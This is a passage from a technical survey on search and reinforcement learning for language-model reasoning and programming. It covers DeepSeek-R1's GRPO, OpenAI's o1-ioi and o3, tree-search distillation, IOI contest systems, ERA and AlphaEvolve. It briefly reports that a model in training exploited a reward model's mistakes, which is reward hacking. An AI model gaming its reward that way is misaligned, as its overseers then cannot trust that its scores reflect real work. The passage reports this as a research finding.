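*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a detailed account of the training. The researchers started with a model that had learned to predict text, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Each answer can be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit that DeepSeek doubled late in the training.
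2. A program checks the answers. For code, it compiles each solution and runs the tests.
3. Each answer gets a score relative to the other answers to the same question, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is its own reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 rewards.
4. Training makes the text of answers with a positive A more likely and the text of answers with a negative A less likely.

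If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage (A) of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question.

Nobody tells the model which steps were good, but if answers that include a check are correct more often, training makes checking more common. During 10,400 rounds of training, the model's answers grew much longer, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering earlier steps.

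The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, had further training, some of it on written examples. It reached a rating of 2029 on Codeforces, a programming contest website with ratings similar to those in chess. DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model but isn't a reasoning model, reached 1134.

DeepSeek also compared long reasoning with repeated sampling. On 366 problems from mathematics contests, DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and a majority vote among 16 of its answers hardly helped, although it used more tokens in total than DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2024, a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o from 9.3% to only 13.4%. The researchers' explanation is that independent samples can't build on each other. This is plausible, but the two models differ in many ways besides backtracking. Repeated sampling should also do better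 in programming than these figures suggest, because tests on code can pick out a rare correct answer, while voting finds the most common one.

Board games allow a closer comparison of search inside and outside the model. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tried both with language models that had learned the rules of several games. In the external version, the model guided an MCTS. In the internal version, it wrote out a tree of possible moves as text and then chose a move. Both kinds of search improved the win rate against strong programs, and play reached grandmaster level in chess. However, a model can learn the rules of chess almost perfectly, so neither version involved the unreliable scores that make program search difficult.

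Models can also learn to search from examples. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models* (2024) uses correct solutions as landmarks in the model's own search to produce written records of successful searches. Training on these records made the model better at repairing its own code on problems from CodeContests and Codeforces.

### The expectation that OpenAI was using tree search

Before any of this was public, many people expected OpenAI's next advance to look like AlphaGo. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve some school-level mathematics problems, and that some people at the company thought it might be a breakthrough. The name suggested a combination of Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning, and A*, a classic search algorithm. Commentators soon linked the project to MCTS.

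Goedecke, in *MCTS and LLMs*, found MCTS exciting for mathematics and perhaps for code, but saw no way for it to produce a superhuman planner in general. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Planning in LLMs: Insights from AlphaGo* asked where the improvement would come from. AlphaZero could learn from search because it had a perfect simulator of the game. A language model that searches for answers that a second language model rates highly may just learn to exploit the second model's mistakes. Code falls between these cases because running a program gives real but incomplete information about it.

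In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 did far better than previous models on ARC-AGI. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, suggested that o3 answered by searching over possible chains of thought, perhaps in a way similar to AlphaZero's tree search, with some kind of evaluator model guiding it. He made clear that he was speculating.

OpenAI's own account, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), came out two months later. It describes o1, the company's first reasoning model, as a language model trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought, and o3 as the result of much more of this training. It describes no tree search or evaluator model in o3, but OpenAI has published little about the training, so tree search could have been used there. The best public evidence is that o3 searches in ordinary text, which counts against Chollet's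 conjecture but doesn't settle the matter.

### OpenAI's comparison of learned and hand-built search

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* is mainly a test of whether a search method designed by people still helps once a model has learned to search for itself. OpenAI compared three systems: o1, o3, and o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming. The company built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming contest for school students, and gave it a hand-built method for choosing among its programs:

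1. Split each problem into its subtasks, which the contest scores separately, and draw 10,000 independent programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model write programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input follows the rules. Keep 256 inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accept.
3. Run every candidate on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs in the same cluster.
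4. Rank the clusters with a learned scoring function, and subtract points for errors, for failed public tests, and for programs already submitted from the same cluster.
5. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask.

This is repeated sampling followed by careful selection, much like AlphaCode's method in 2022. It isn't MCTS, because no program depends on the results of an earlier one.

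OpenAI estimated each system's Codeforces rating by simulating contests held after the models' training cut-off. The ratings had already changed substantially between GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11 |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | 96 |
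| o1-ioi with the full selection method | 2214 | 98 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8 |

The hand-built method added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating, 285 of them from simply rejecting programs that failed the public tests. Without the method, o3 scored 510 points higher than o1-ioi did with it. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a contestant with a 510-point lead places higher about 95% of the time.

At the IOI, o1-ioi competed under the same limits as the human contestants, with 50 submissions per problem and ten hours in total. It scored 213 out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection method missed many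 of them.

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems, and it scored 395.64 with only 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. During its reasoning, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared its outputs with those of the fast program. OpenAI's engineers had built a similar check into o1-ioi by hand, but o3 learned to do this in training.

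The results show that training can replace much of the hand-built search, but they do not measure how much of o3's lead came from learning to search. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computation than o1, and the version tested on the IOI was also trained on newer data. OpenAI did not try the hand-built method on o3, which might have raised its score further. At the IOI, o3 also sampled over a thousand programs for each problem rather than relying on a single chain of thought. Because neither system used tree search, the comparison provides little evidence about MCTS.

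Reasoning also helped with ordinary software. On SWE-bench Verified, with each model given five tries per issue, o3's solve rate was 22.8 percentage points higher than o1's. None of the models used a specialised search method here.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt at tree search

Early in the development of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's researchers tried MCTS, aiming to copy AlphaZero's cycle of search and training. They had the language model mark the steps in its reasoning with tags, so that each step could become a node in the search tree. A value model guided the search towards an answer. The researchers then trained both models on the answers the search found, and repeated the process with the improved models.

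*DeepSeek-R1* gives two main reasons why Monte Carlo tree search did not scale. First, the space of possible texts is far larger than the search space in chess. The researchers limited how far the search could extend each node to keep the tree manageable, but then the model could get stuck with a mediocre solution because the better ones lay outside the tree. Second, they found it hard to train a value model that judged individual steps accurately. The value model guides every step of the search, so its errors directly lower the quality of the answers. AlphaZero's network kept improving as it played, but theirs did not improve enough to sustain the cycle of search and training.

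Process reward models caused similar trouble. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct, and the language model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Training therefore used rewards that depend mostly on the final answer.

The researchers wrote that their failures did not show MCTS to be incapable of producing good reasoning models, though some people have taken the result as proof that it doesn't work for language models. They concluded that MCTS can improve a model's answers at test time if a good value model is already available, but they could not make the model improve itself by learning from its own searches. They published no scores from the attempt, so it is hard to know how close it came.

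DeepSeek-R1 sometimes follows a wrong line of thought and never leaves it, so a fresh start can help. On AIME 2024, it answered 79.8% of the questions correctly with a single attempt and 86.7% with majority voting. At least one of 64 attempts was correct for 90.0% of the questions. The researchers suggest that MCTS could also complement long reasoning, but the improvement they report is from voting.

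Finbarr Timbers, an AI researcher, has suggested a simpler explanation for the failure, which is that DeepSeek used UCT when it should have used PUCT. Ayush Tambde, writing as at2005, repeats this explanation in the blog post *Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO* (2026). The explanation has some merit because PUCT handles large numbers of children better, so a search with PUCT might have needed less severe limits on the tree.

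But a better selection rule would not have fixed the value model, which seems like the harder problem. Ugadiarov and colleagues also found weaknesses in PUCT when they gave it a larger budget. DeepSeek's researchers didn't name their selection rule when they described the attempt, so the dispute is hard to resolve without repeating the experiment.

### Tree search as a source of training data

Other researchers have since had some success with tree search during training. One motive is that, as described above, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question when every attempt at it fails. A tree search might find a correct answer that a handful of independent attempts would miss, and training on that answer would distil the search into the model. In earlier work, however, a model trained on programs found by PG-TD solved no more problems than one trained on ordinary samples.

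Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, applied the idea to a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already had 3,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on its way to an average of 61.7% on six mathematics benchmarks. Searching on every training problem would have taken too much computation, so they first had the model attempt each problem four times and kept only the ones that it solved less than 25% of the time. The rest of the method works as follows:

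1. For each hard problem, grow a tree in which every node is a step of reasoning, and check each finished answer.
2. If no answer is correct, pick the wrong solution that the model was most confident about and use it as an example of what to avoid.
3. Pass +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one back along the path, with more weight on later steps. In a ten-step solution, the fifth step gets half the weight of the last.
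4. Train the model on each step according to that step's own value, instead of giving the whole text a single reward.
5. Store the correct solutions, so that the search does not have to find them again in the next round.

DeepSearch also compares all the unexpanded nodes in the tree directly and continues from the best one, instead of working down from the root.

The table shows what happened when the researchers trained the same starting model further, with and without the search.

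| Further training | Steps | GPU hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 325 | 326 | 61.78% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 785 | 789 | 62.08% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95% |

The fairest comparison is between the two runs of about 330 GPU hours, where DeepSearch leads by 1.2 percentage points. Each training step with search took more than six times as long as an ordinary step but improved the model more. Ordinary training had almost stopped improving this model, which is when a different method is most likely to help.

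Tree search alone did not improve the model. The first version of DeepSearch, which used a simpler rule for updating the values, scored 60.27%, lower than the model it started from. Most of the recovery came from better ways of turning the search results into a training signal, and the new way of choosing nodes added the last 0.6 points. DeepSeek might have run into a similar difficulty. Wu and colleagues tested only one small model, on mathematics and not on code, and they had exact answers to check against, so their search didn't need a trained value model.

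Tambde's experiment is closer to AlphaZero's cycle, though on a much smaller scale. He used MCTS to find stronger reasoning paths, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. AI Paper Delta's *PPO를 활용한 언어 모델의 Tree Search Distillation*, a Korean summary of his post, reports that he began with GSM8K, where the search method performed almost the same as GRPO. He then switched to Countdown, a game of combining four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With no search at test time, the trained model solved 11.3% of the puzzles, up from 3.1% before training. CISPO, a reinforcement learning method without tree search, reached 8.4%, and best-of-N reached 7.7%.

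These results suggest that a model can keep some of the benefit of search after the search is removed. But Tambde acknowledged in an online discussion of the post that MCTS uses more computation than GRPO to produce each training example, which may explain some of its lead. He also chose Countdown because it rewards trying many combinations, after the first task showed no effect. The method may help with programming if hard programming problems are more like Countdown than GSM8K.

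A tree can also be useful in training without finding better answers. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method for training agents that builds a tree to reduce random variation in the training signal. If several attempts share the same beginning, any difference in their results must come from what happened later, which makes it easier to tell which actions deserve credit. The trained agent does no tree search when it works on a task.

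### Contest systems that still search

External search is still useful in programming contests, even with reasoning models. The systems with the best-documented results generate hundreds or thousands of programs, each with its own long chain of thought, and choose among them.

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, built GenCluster around gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Like o1-ioi's method, GenCluster draws thousands of programs for each subtask and clusters those that behave identically on generated inputs. It then ranks the clusters with a tournament in which each cluster plays ten matches against randomly chosen opponents. In each match, the language model compares the program with the longest chain of thought from each cluster and picks the better one.

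With 5,000 programs per subtask and the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem, GenCluster scored 446.75 on the 2025 IOI problems. The gold medal threshold was 438.3, and no system based on an open-weight model had reached it before. The researchers also tried other ways of choosing from the same programs:

| Selection method | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest chain of thought | 277 |
| Largest clusters | 300 |
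| Random | 300 |
| Clusters with the most common outputs | 314 |
| Tournament, with a random program from each cluster | 406 |
| Tournament, with the longest chain of thought from each cluster | 447 |

The choice of selection method changed the score by about 170 points. Submitting the programs with the longest chains of thought, which is close to what OpenAI did with o3, was worse than choosing at random. Long reasoning may indicate care when two programs behave identically, but across a whole problem it may mean the model was confused.

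The model mattered at least as much as the method. Samadi and colleagues also generated 5,000 programs per subtask with each of three other open-weight models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1. None of the three would have earned a gold medal, even with unlimited submissions. GenCluster's own score rose slowly, from 332 with 50 programs per subtask to 447 with 5,000.

GenCluster does not use the results of its submissions to write better programs. Its successor does. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe GenCorrect, which runs for up to five rounds on each problem:

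1. Generate up to 200 programs and discard those that don't compile.
2. Choose ten that differ as much as possible from each other.
3. Submit them and record which subtasks each one solves.
4. Choose three of the submitted programs, so that together they preserve the subtasks already solved, address the ones still missing and keep some variety.
5. Show these programs and their scores to the model, and start the next round.

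Like tree search, GenCorrect uses earlier results to decide what to try next. But it keeps no visit counts, has no selection rule such as UCT, and gives each round a fixed budget.

The researchers tested GenCorrect with two Nvidia models, after extra training on contest problems. Before that training, the smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 130 on the 2025 IOI problems with a single attempt at each. Training on solutions written by a stronger model raised the score to 280, reinforcement learning added only 11 points, and GenCorrect brought it to 468. The larger model, with 550 billion parameters, scored 304 with a single attempt per problem and 502 with GenCorrect.

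It is less clear whether the rounds of feedback help the models write programs they could not have written otherwise. When each subtask is scored by the best of 200 independent programs, with no limit on submissions, the small model scores 461 and the large one 505. GenCorrect scores about the same, although it generates up to 1,000 programs per problem. Its main benefit may be finding good programs within 50 submissions. Ficek and colleagues did not compare it with 1,000 independent programs, which would test whether refinement beats plain sampling with the same number of programs.

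The kind of feedback also mattered. At the 2025 finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, a submission either solved the whole problem or earned nothing. The larger model improved only from 9.0 to 9.6 solved problems out of 12 and stopped improving after two rounds. Scores for separate subtasks let the model build on partial solutions, just as early checks do in the coin-flip example. Most programming tasks provide neither subtask scores nor early checks. GenCorrect also depends on an official grader that runs the hidden tests after every submission, and software developers rarely have one.

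For the 2026 IOI, Ficek and colleagues adapted the larger model and ran it during the contest, before the problems were public. It had the same time limits, submission limits and ban on internet access as the human contestants, but could use up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. To generate more programs, they ran a compressed version of the model that was 3.7 times as fast, even though compression had lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. In the last round, the system wrote 1,000 programs per problem and used generated tests to choose the final ten.

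It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27 and the gold medal threshold was 361.12. The run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it, but Ficek and colleagues believe it was the first time an AI system had outscored every human contestant on a set of IOI problems. In five later runs, the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.7, and its lowest score, 495.0, was about three points below the best human result.

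## Long searches for better algorithms and scientific software

GenCorrect improved its programs partly because the contest's grader gave marks for each subtask. Many problems in science and engineering provide this kind of feedback by default. A program that forecasts hospital admissions can be scored by its average error, and one that assigns jobs to machines in a data centre by how much capacity it leaves unused. Nobody knows the best possible score, so the search has no natural end, and a slightly better program is useful even if a much better one exists.

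Explicit search is still in regular use for such problems. The score shows small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss. AB-MCTS made its largest gains on machine learning tasks of this type. These searches commonly try hundreds or thousands of versions of a program, compared with perhaps a few dozen programs for an ordinary programming exercise.

### Choosing which version to revise

Most of these systems repeat the same cycle. They pick an earlier program, have a language model revise it, run the new version, and store it with its score. They differ mainly in how they pick:

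- Greedy search always revises the best program so far.
- Tree search keeps every program and prefers high scores, but gives a bonus to programs that it has seldom revised.
- Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and picks parents at random, with better odds for higher scores. The model may see several programs at once and combine their ideas, and low-scoring programs eventually drop out.

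Suppose three forecasting programs score 0.80, 0.78 and 0.60, and six revisions of the first have failed to improve it. Greedy search would revise the first program again, while tree search would probably revise the second. One evolutionary rule rescales the scores so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1, then picks a program with probability proportional to its new score, which gives the three programs chances of 53%, 47% and 0%.

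The program at 0.60 may still be worth keeping, because switching to a better algorithm often lowers the score until the new one is tuned. *MuEvo* (2026) describes a system, MCTS-AHD, that keeps every program in a tree for this reason, so that a branch's score can fall before it rises. Some of MCTS-AHD's actions also combine several programs into a new one, as evolutionary methods do. Many systems mix tree search and evolution.

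### Google's search for scientific software

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system that pairs a language model with a form of tree search. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick the program with the highest value under a rule based on PUCT.
2. Show the language model that program, its score and a description of the task. The prompt can also include a research idea, such as a summary of a published method.
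3. Run the model's new version and score it.
4. Add the new version to the tree as a child, and add one visit to each of its ancestors.

The selection rule is

R + c·(1/M)·√N / (1 + n)

where R is the program's rank among all the programs so far, M is the number of programs in the tree, N is the total number of visits to all of them, and n is the number of visits to this one. A new program starts with one visit and gains another for every descendant. The researchers set c to 1.

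ERA gives every program the same prior, 1/M, where ordinary PUCT would use the language model's probabilities. The model therefore influences the search only through the code it writes. The search also compares all the programs in the tree at once instead of walking down from the root, and it uses each program's rank rather than an average over its descendants. Aygün and colleagues consider the method closer to Flat UCB, a simple bandit rule, than to the MCTS in AlphaZero.

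The search becomes greedier as the tree grows, because the rule's exploration bonus shrinks. Suppose ranks run from 0 to 1 and a tree has 100 programs with an average depth of 8, which gives 900 visits. A program with no descendants gets a bonus of 0.15, and one with ten descendants gets 0.025. If the best program has ten descendants, the search will choose a program with no descendants and a rank of 0.88 over it. In a tree of 1,000 programs with the same average depth, the bonus for a program with no descendants is only 0.047.

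The researchers developed ERA using 16 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. On these competitions, ERA beat both the best of 1,000 independent programs and AIDE, an agent that searches greedily. Its score often jumped abruptly when the search found a new strategy, then levelled off after 300 to 1,000 programs. Because the researchers had tuned ERA on these competitions, its results on other tasks are better evidence.

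The comparison between ERA and independent sampling covered two scientific tasks and five language models. ERA tried 128 programs and the sampling baseline tried 1,000. The first task, combining cell data, is scored so that higher is better, while the second, forecasting flu, is measured by error, so lower is better.

| Model | Cell data, best of 1,000 | Cell data, ERA | Flu, best of 1,000 | Flu, ERA |
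|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.631 | 0.655 | 106.6 | 93.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.613 | 0.633 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.650 | 0.658 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.674 | 0.667 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.664 | 92.4 | 72.7 |

ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons, with about an eighth as many programs. Repeated runs typically differ by about 0.01 on the cell data and about 1 on the flu forecasts, so both of its leads with Claude Sonnet 4.6 could be due to chance. The largest gain was a 21% lower error on the flu forecasts with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But independent sampling never revises a program, so these figures combine the benefit of revision with the benefit of using tree search to choose which programs to revise. AIDE is a closer comparison because it revises its programs, though its prompts also differ from ERA's.

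ERA's results against human experts are more striking. The cell task uses measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. Data from different laboratories contain technical differences, and a program has to remove these without erasing the biological ones. Aygün and colleagues ran the search on one dataset and tested the results on six others from a public benchmark. When they gave ERA summaries of nine published methods, it produced better versions of eight. The best program scored 14% higher than the top published method. Part of its advantage came from combining two existing methods, ComBat and BBKNN, which the search first did at attempt 429. Of the 87 methods that ERA produced, 40 beat everything on the leaderboard, and 29 of those 40 came from prompts to combine two methods.

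ERA's forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States had an average error of 26, compared with 29 for the official forecast, which combines the work of many expert teams. The test was retrospective and used the data as they stood in May 2025, so ERA may have benefited from corrections that the teams did not have at the time.

For general time-series forecasting, the researchers ran a separate search on each of 92 datasets, and the combined results beat every entry on the May 2025 leaderboard. They also searched for a single program for all 97 datasets in the benchmark. Its error fell from 0.82 to 0.77 after they allowed more configurations and suggested a public-holiday software library, and then to 0.734 after another search. ERA also reached expert level in labelling satellite images, predicting brain activity in zebrafish and calculating difficult integrals.

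People contributed a good deal to these results by defining the score, choosing the data and often supplying the idea that the search developed.

### Does the search method or the editing matter more?

In the Meta study *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) separated the method for choosing a program from the way the language model edits it. They tested agents on 22 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, with 24 hours and one graphics processor per competition, and scored them by the share of attempts that would have won a medal.

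They began with AIDE's editing operations, which draft a new program, debug one that crashes or improve one that works. The prompts for drafting and improving include a running summary of everything AIDE has tried. With these operations, greedy, evolutionary and MCTS searches performed almost equally well. Changing the size of the exploration bonus in MCTS did not help much.

The researchers then rewrote the operations in three ways:

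- The prompt asks for simple solutions at first and for more complex ones as a program gains children.
- When the model drafts or improves a program, it sees only the other children of the same parent, which encourages it to try something different. When it debugs, it sees all the earlier attempts to fix that program.
- The prompt tells reasoning models to think explicitly before they answer, which helped to double the amount of text they wrote.

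With DeepSeek-R1 as the language model, the new editing operations raised greedy search's medal rate by 5.7 points, from 39.8% to 45.5%. Replacing greedy search with MCTS added another 1.5 points, bringing the rate to 47%. With OpenAI's o3, greedy search and MCTS won medals at about the same rate, although MCTS won slightly more golds.

The software environment mattered even more. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 35.2% of attempts in earlier published results, and in 45.9% when Toledo and colleagues ran their own version of it in their more reliable environment. Anyone who compared a new tree search in a good environment with published results from a poor one could easily attribute the difference to the search method.

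The study also shows that a long search can overfit to its validation data. The agents scored their programs on this data and submitted the one with the highest score. Over 24 hours, AIDE's validation results kept rising while its results on the hidden test data levelled off and then fell slightly. If the researchers had used the test data to pick the final program from each search, the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 points higher. For MCTS and evolutionary search, this would have worked as well as using the test data throughout the search, so they were already finding good programs but not submitting them. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar problem with programs that pass weak tests.

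A newer agent from this line of work, *AIRA_2* (2026), reached an average percentile rank of 81.5% on 30 of the competitions after 24 hours, against 72.7% for the strongest baseline. Tripling the time to 72 hours raised its rank to only 83.1%.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on 18 machine learning research problems. Six agents used the same language model, the same code editor and a budget of 100 experiments per run, so they differed mainly in how they decided what to try. A greedy agent called Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it improves the score, achieved an average improvement of 0.192 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 0.193 for the best tree search, from The AI Scientist v2. Meta's MCTS agent came last. It was one of the slowest to make its first improvement and made more of its gains late in the run, so 100 experiments may have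 been too few.

The greedy agent did best on problems where many small changes helped, and it got stuck where few did. Zou and colleagues therefore built an agent that starts greedily and explores several branches once progress stalls, and it outperformed the other six. They also found no significant link between an agent's final performance and how many kinds of solution it had tried. In the Scattered Forest Search experiments, by contrast, variety explained most of the gain. Independent attempts at a short exercise need variety because only one has to succeed, but on a long research problem an agent may do better by developing one direction thoroughly.

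### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's best-known systems of this type use evolutionary search instead of tree search. The first, FunSearch, combined a language model with an evolving collection of short Python functions. It became known for a result on the cap set problem, which is to find the most points one can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line.

FunSearch needed many attempts. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), it generated 2 million programs for one instance of a related problem, at a cost of $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that only 4 of 140 runs found the cap set result. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 25% chance of finding it at least once.

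Its successor works with much larger programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines at once |
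| Effect of a better language model | None | Better results |

A user gives AlphaEvolve a starting program, marks the parts it may change and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following steps:

1. Take a parent program from the database, along with several others as inspiration.
2. Put them in a prompt with their scores and any background material.
3. Have a language model propose changes to the parent. The original system used a fast version of Gemini for most of the ideas and a stronger, slower one for occasional better ones.
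4. Test the new program on easy cases first, and continue to harder ones only if it does well.
5. Store promising programs in the database.

The database has to prevent one successful program and its near-copies from crowding out other programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve does this with islands and MAP-Elites. Islands are separate populations that evolve mostly on their own. MAP-Elites sorts programs into categories, for example by length or complexity, and keeps the best in each. A long program with a mediocre score can then survive if no other program in its length category scores higher. The exploration bonus in tree search has the same purpose, but it protects programs that have had few revisions rather than unusual ones.

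Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres and sped up the training of the language model it was using. These results are new and useful, but people had to set up each search and choose problems that a computer could score.

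*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type. It also uses islands, several language models, and prompts that ask the models to combine programs, refine one program in depth or rewrite the instructions. CodeEvolve with open-weight models did well for its cost in comparisons that included the published results of closed systems. With a single open-weight model and default settings, it was also competitive with EoH, an earlier evolutionary method, at designing heuristics (practical rules for hard optimisation problems).

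### Evolution and tree search with the same number of tokens

None of these results show that an evolving archive is better than a simpler search. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 AtCoder Heuristic Contest problems that have no known exact solution. Every method used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a limit of 600,000 tokens per problem, which cost about four dollars. The limit included calls to the model that wrote no program. Higher scores are better.

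| Method | Programs tried | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve (evolutionary archive) | 27 | 1402 |
| Best of N | 96 | 1426 |
| AIDE (greedy tree) | 47 | 1429 |
| One long series of revisions | 36 | 1458 |
| FlashEvolve (short series, usually from the best program) | 41 | 1542 |
| Short series, each from scratch | 54 | 1560 |

Short series of up to six revisions did best, and it did not matter much whether each series started from the best program so far or from nothing. The evolutionary method tried few programs because archived examples filled almost half of each prompt used to write one. Token use does not fully explain the results, however, since in an earlier batch ShinkaEvolve trailed FlashEvolve by 108 points even with twice as many tokens. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, did even worse in a separate batch.

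That batch also included AB-MCTS, which chooses at each step between writing a new program and revising an old one. It scored 1562, compared with 1563 for the short series of revisions. AB-MCTS wrote about 40% of its programs from scratch and had an average depth of only 0.8, so it behaved much like the simpler method.

The experiment is one of the fairest comparisons available, but four dollars is a small budget for an evolutionary search, and Xu and colleagues used their own adaptations of ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. The differences were also smaller with two other language models. An archive may still be useful in a search over thousands of programs, once the first few ideas have been exhausted.

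### Searching for a better scaffold

A search can also improve the scaffold that runs a language model. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree in which each node is a complete scaffold, including the code that builds prompts, stores information and determines when to stop. A coding agent revises one scaffold at a time and can read the code, scores and records of all earlier ones. The language model inside the scaffold stays the same.

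HarnessFlow picks only from the five best scaffolds so far. With probability 0.65 it picks by score. Otherwise it favours scaffolds with few children, and one with no children is then four times as likely to be picked as one with three. HarnessFlow describes its method as MCTS-based, but the search passes no values up the tree, so each scaffold keeps its own score.

With GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, 15 revisions of the scaffold for each benchmark raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.59% to 69.48%. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 67.1% to 75.4%. Changes in the best scaffold for that benchmark included new tools for searching the repository's history and finding particular functions.

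Meta-Harness, which also rewrites whole scaffolds but keeps no search tree, reached 65.53% with the same number of revisions. The tree may therefore account for up to 3.95 of the 10.89 points, but HarnessFlow also had a library of reusable code that Meta-Harness lacked. When Hong and colleagues removed the library on three benchmarks, HarnessFlow's lead on those benchmarks shrank from 4.5 points to 2.9.

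The selection rule seemed to matter more in another test. HarnessFlow averaged 79.3% across three benchmarks with its usual mixture of selection rules, 73.9% when it selected scaffolds only by score, and 73.7% when it only favored those with few children. Each figure comes from five runs of the finished scaffold, but the search that produced the scaffold was not repeated. With only 15 revisions, one lucky idea could explain much of the five-point gap.

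HarnessFlow's gains were smaller with a stronger model. On three benchmarks where the researchers tried both models, it improved on the starting scaffold by 16.1 points with GPT-5.4-mini and by 9.4 with the full GPT-5.4. Its lead over Meta-Harness fell from 4.8 points to 1.9.

*AgentDiscover* (2026) goes further and removes the fixed search method. A coding agent reads the record of past attempts and decides what to revise, while a separate program scores the results. OpenAI had made a similar change when it replaced o1-ioi's hand-built selection method with o3's reasoning.

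### Matrix multiplication, from tree search to a proof

AI systems have worked on fast matrix multiplication with tree search, evolution and, in 2026, a mathematical proof, which shows how the methods have changed. The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices, or grids of numbers, takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. Researchers count only the multiplications because these determine how fast the work grows for very large matrices (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

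The usual method needs eight multiplications for two-by-two matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method also works if each entry is itself a smaller matrix, so one can split a large matrix into four blocks, split those blocks again, and so on. Each time n doubles, the work grows by a factor of 7 instead of 8, which makes it proportional to n^2.807. In general, a method that multiplies m-by-m matrices with r multiplications, and that works on blocks, gives an exponent of

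log r / log m

Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies four-by-four matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for better methods by turning the problem into a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts a simple array representing one multiplication, and the goal is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor played using AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and MCTS, without a language model. It found a method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic modulo 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0.

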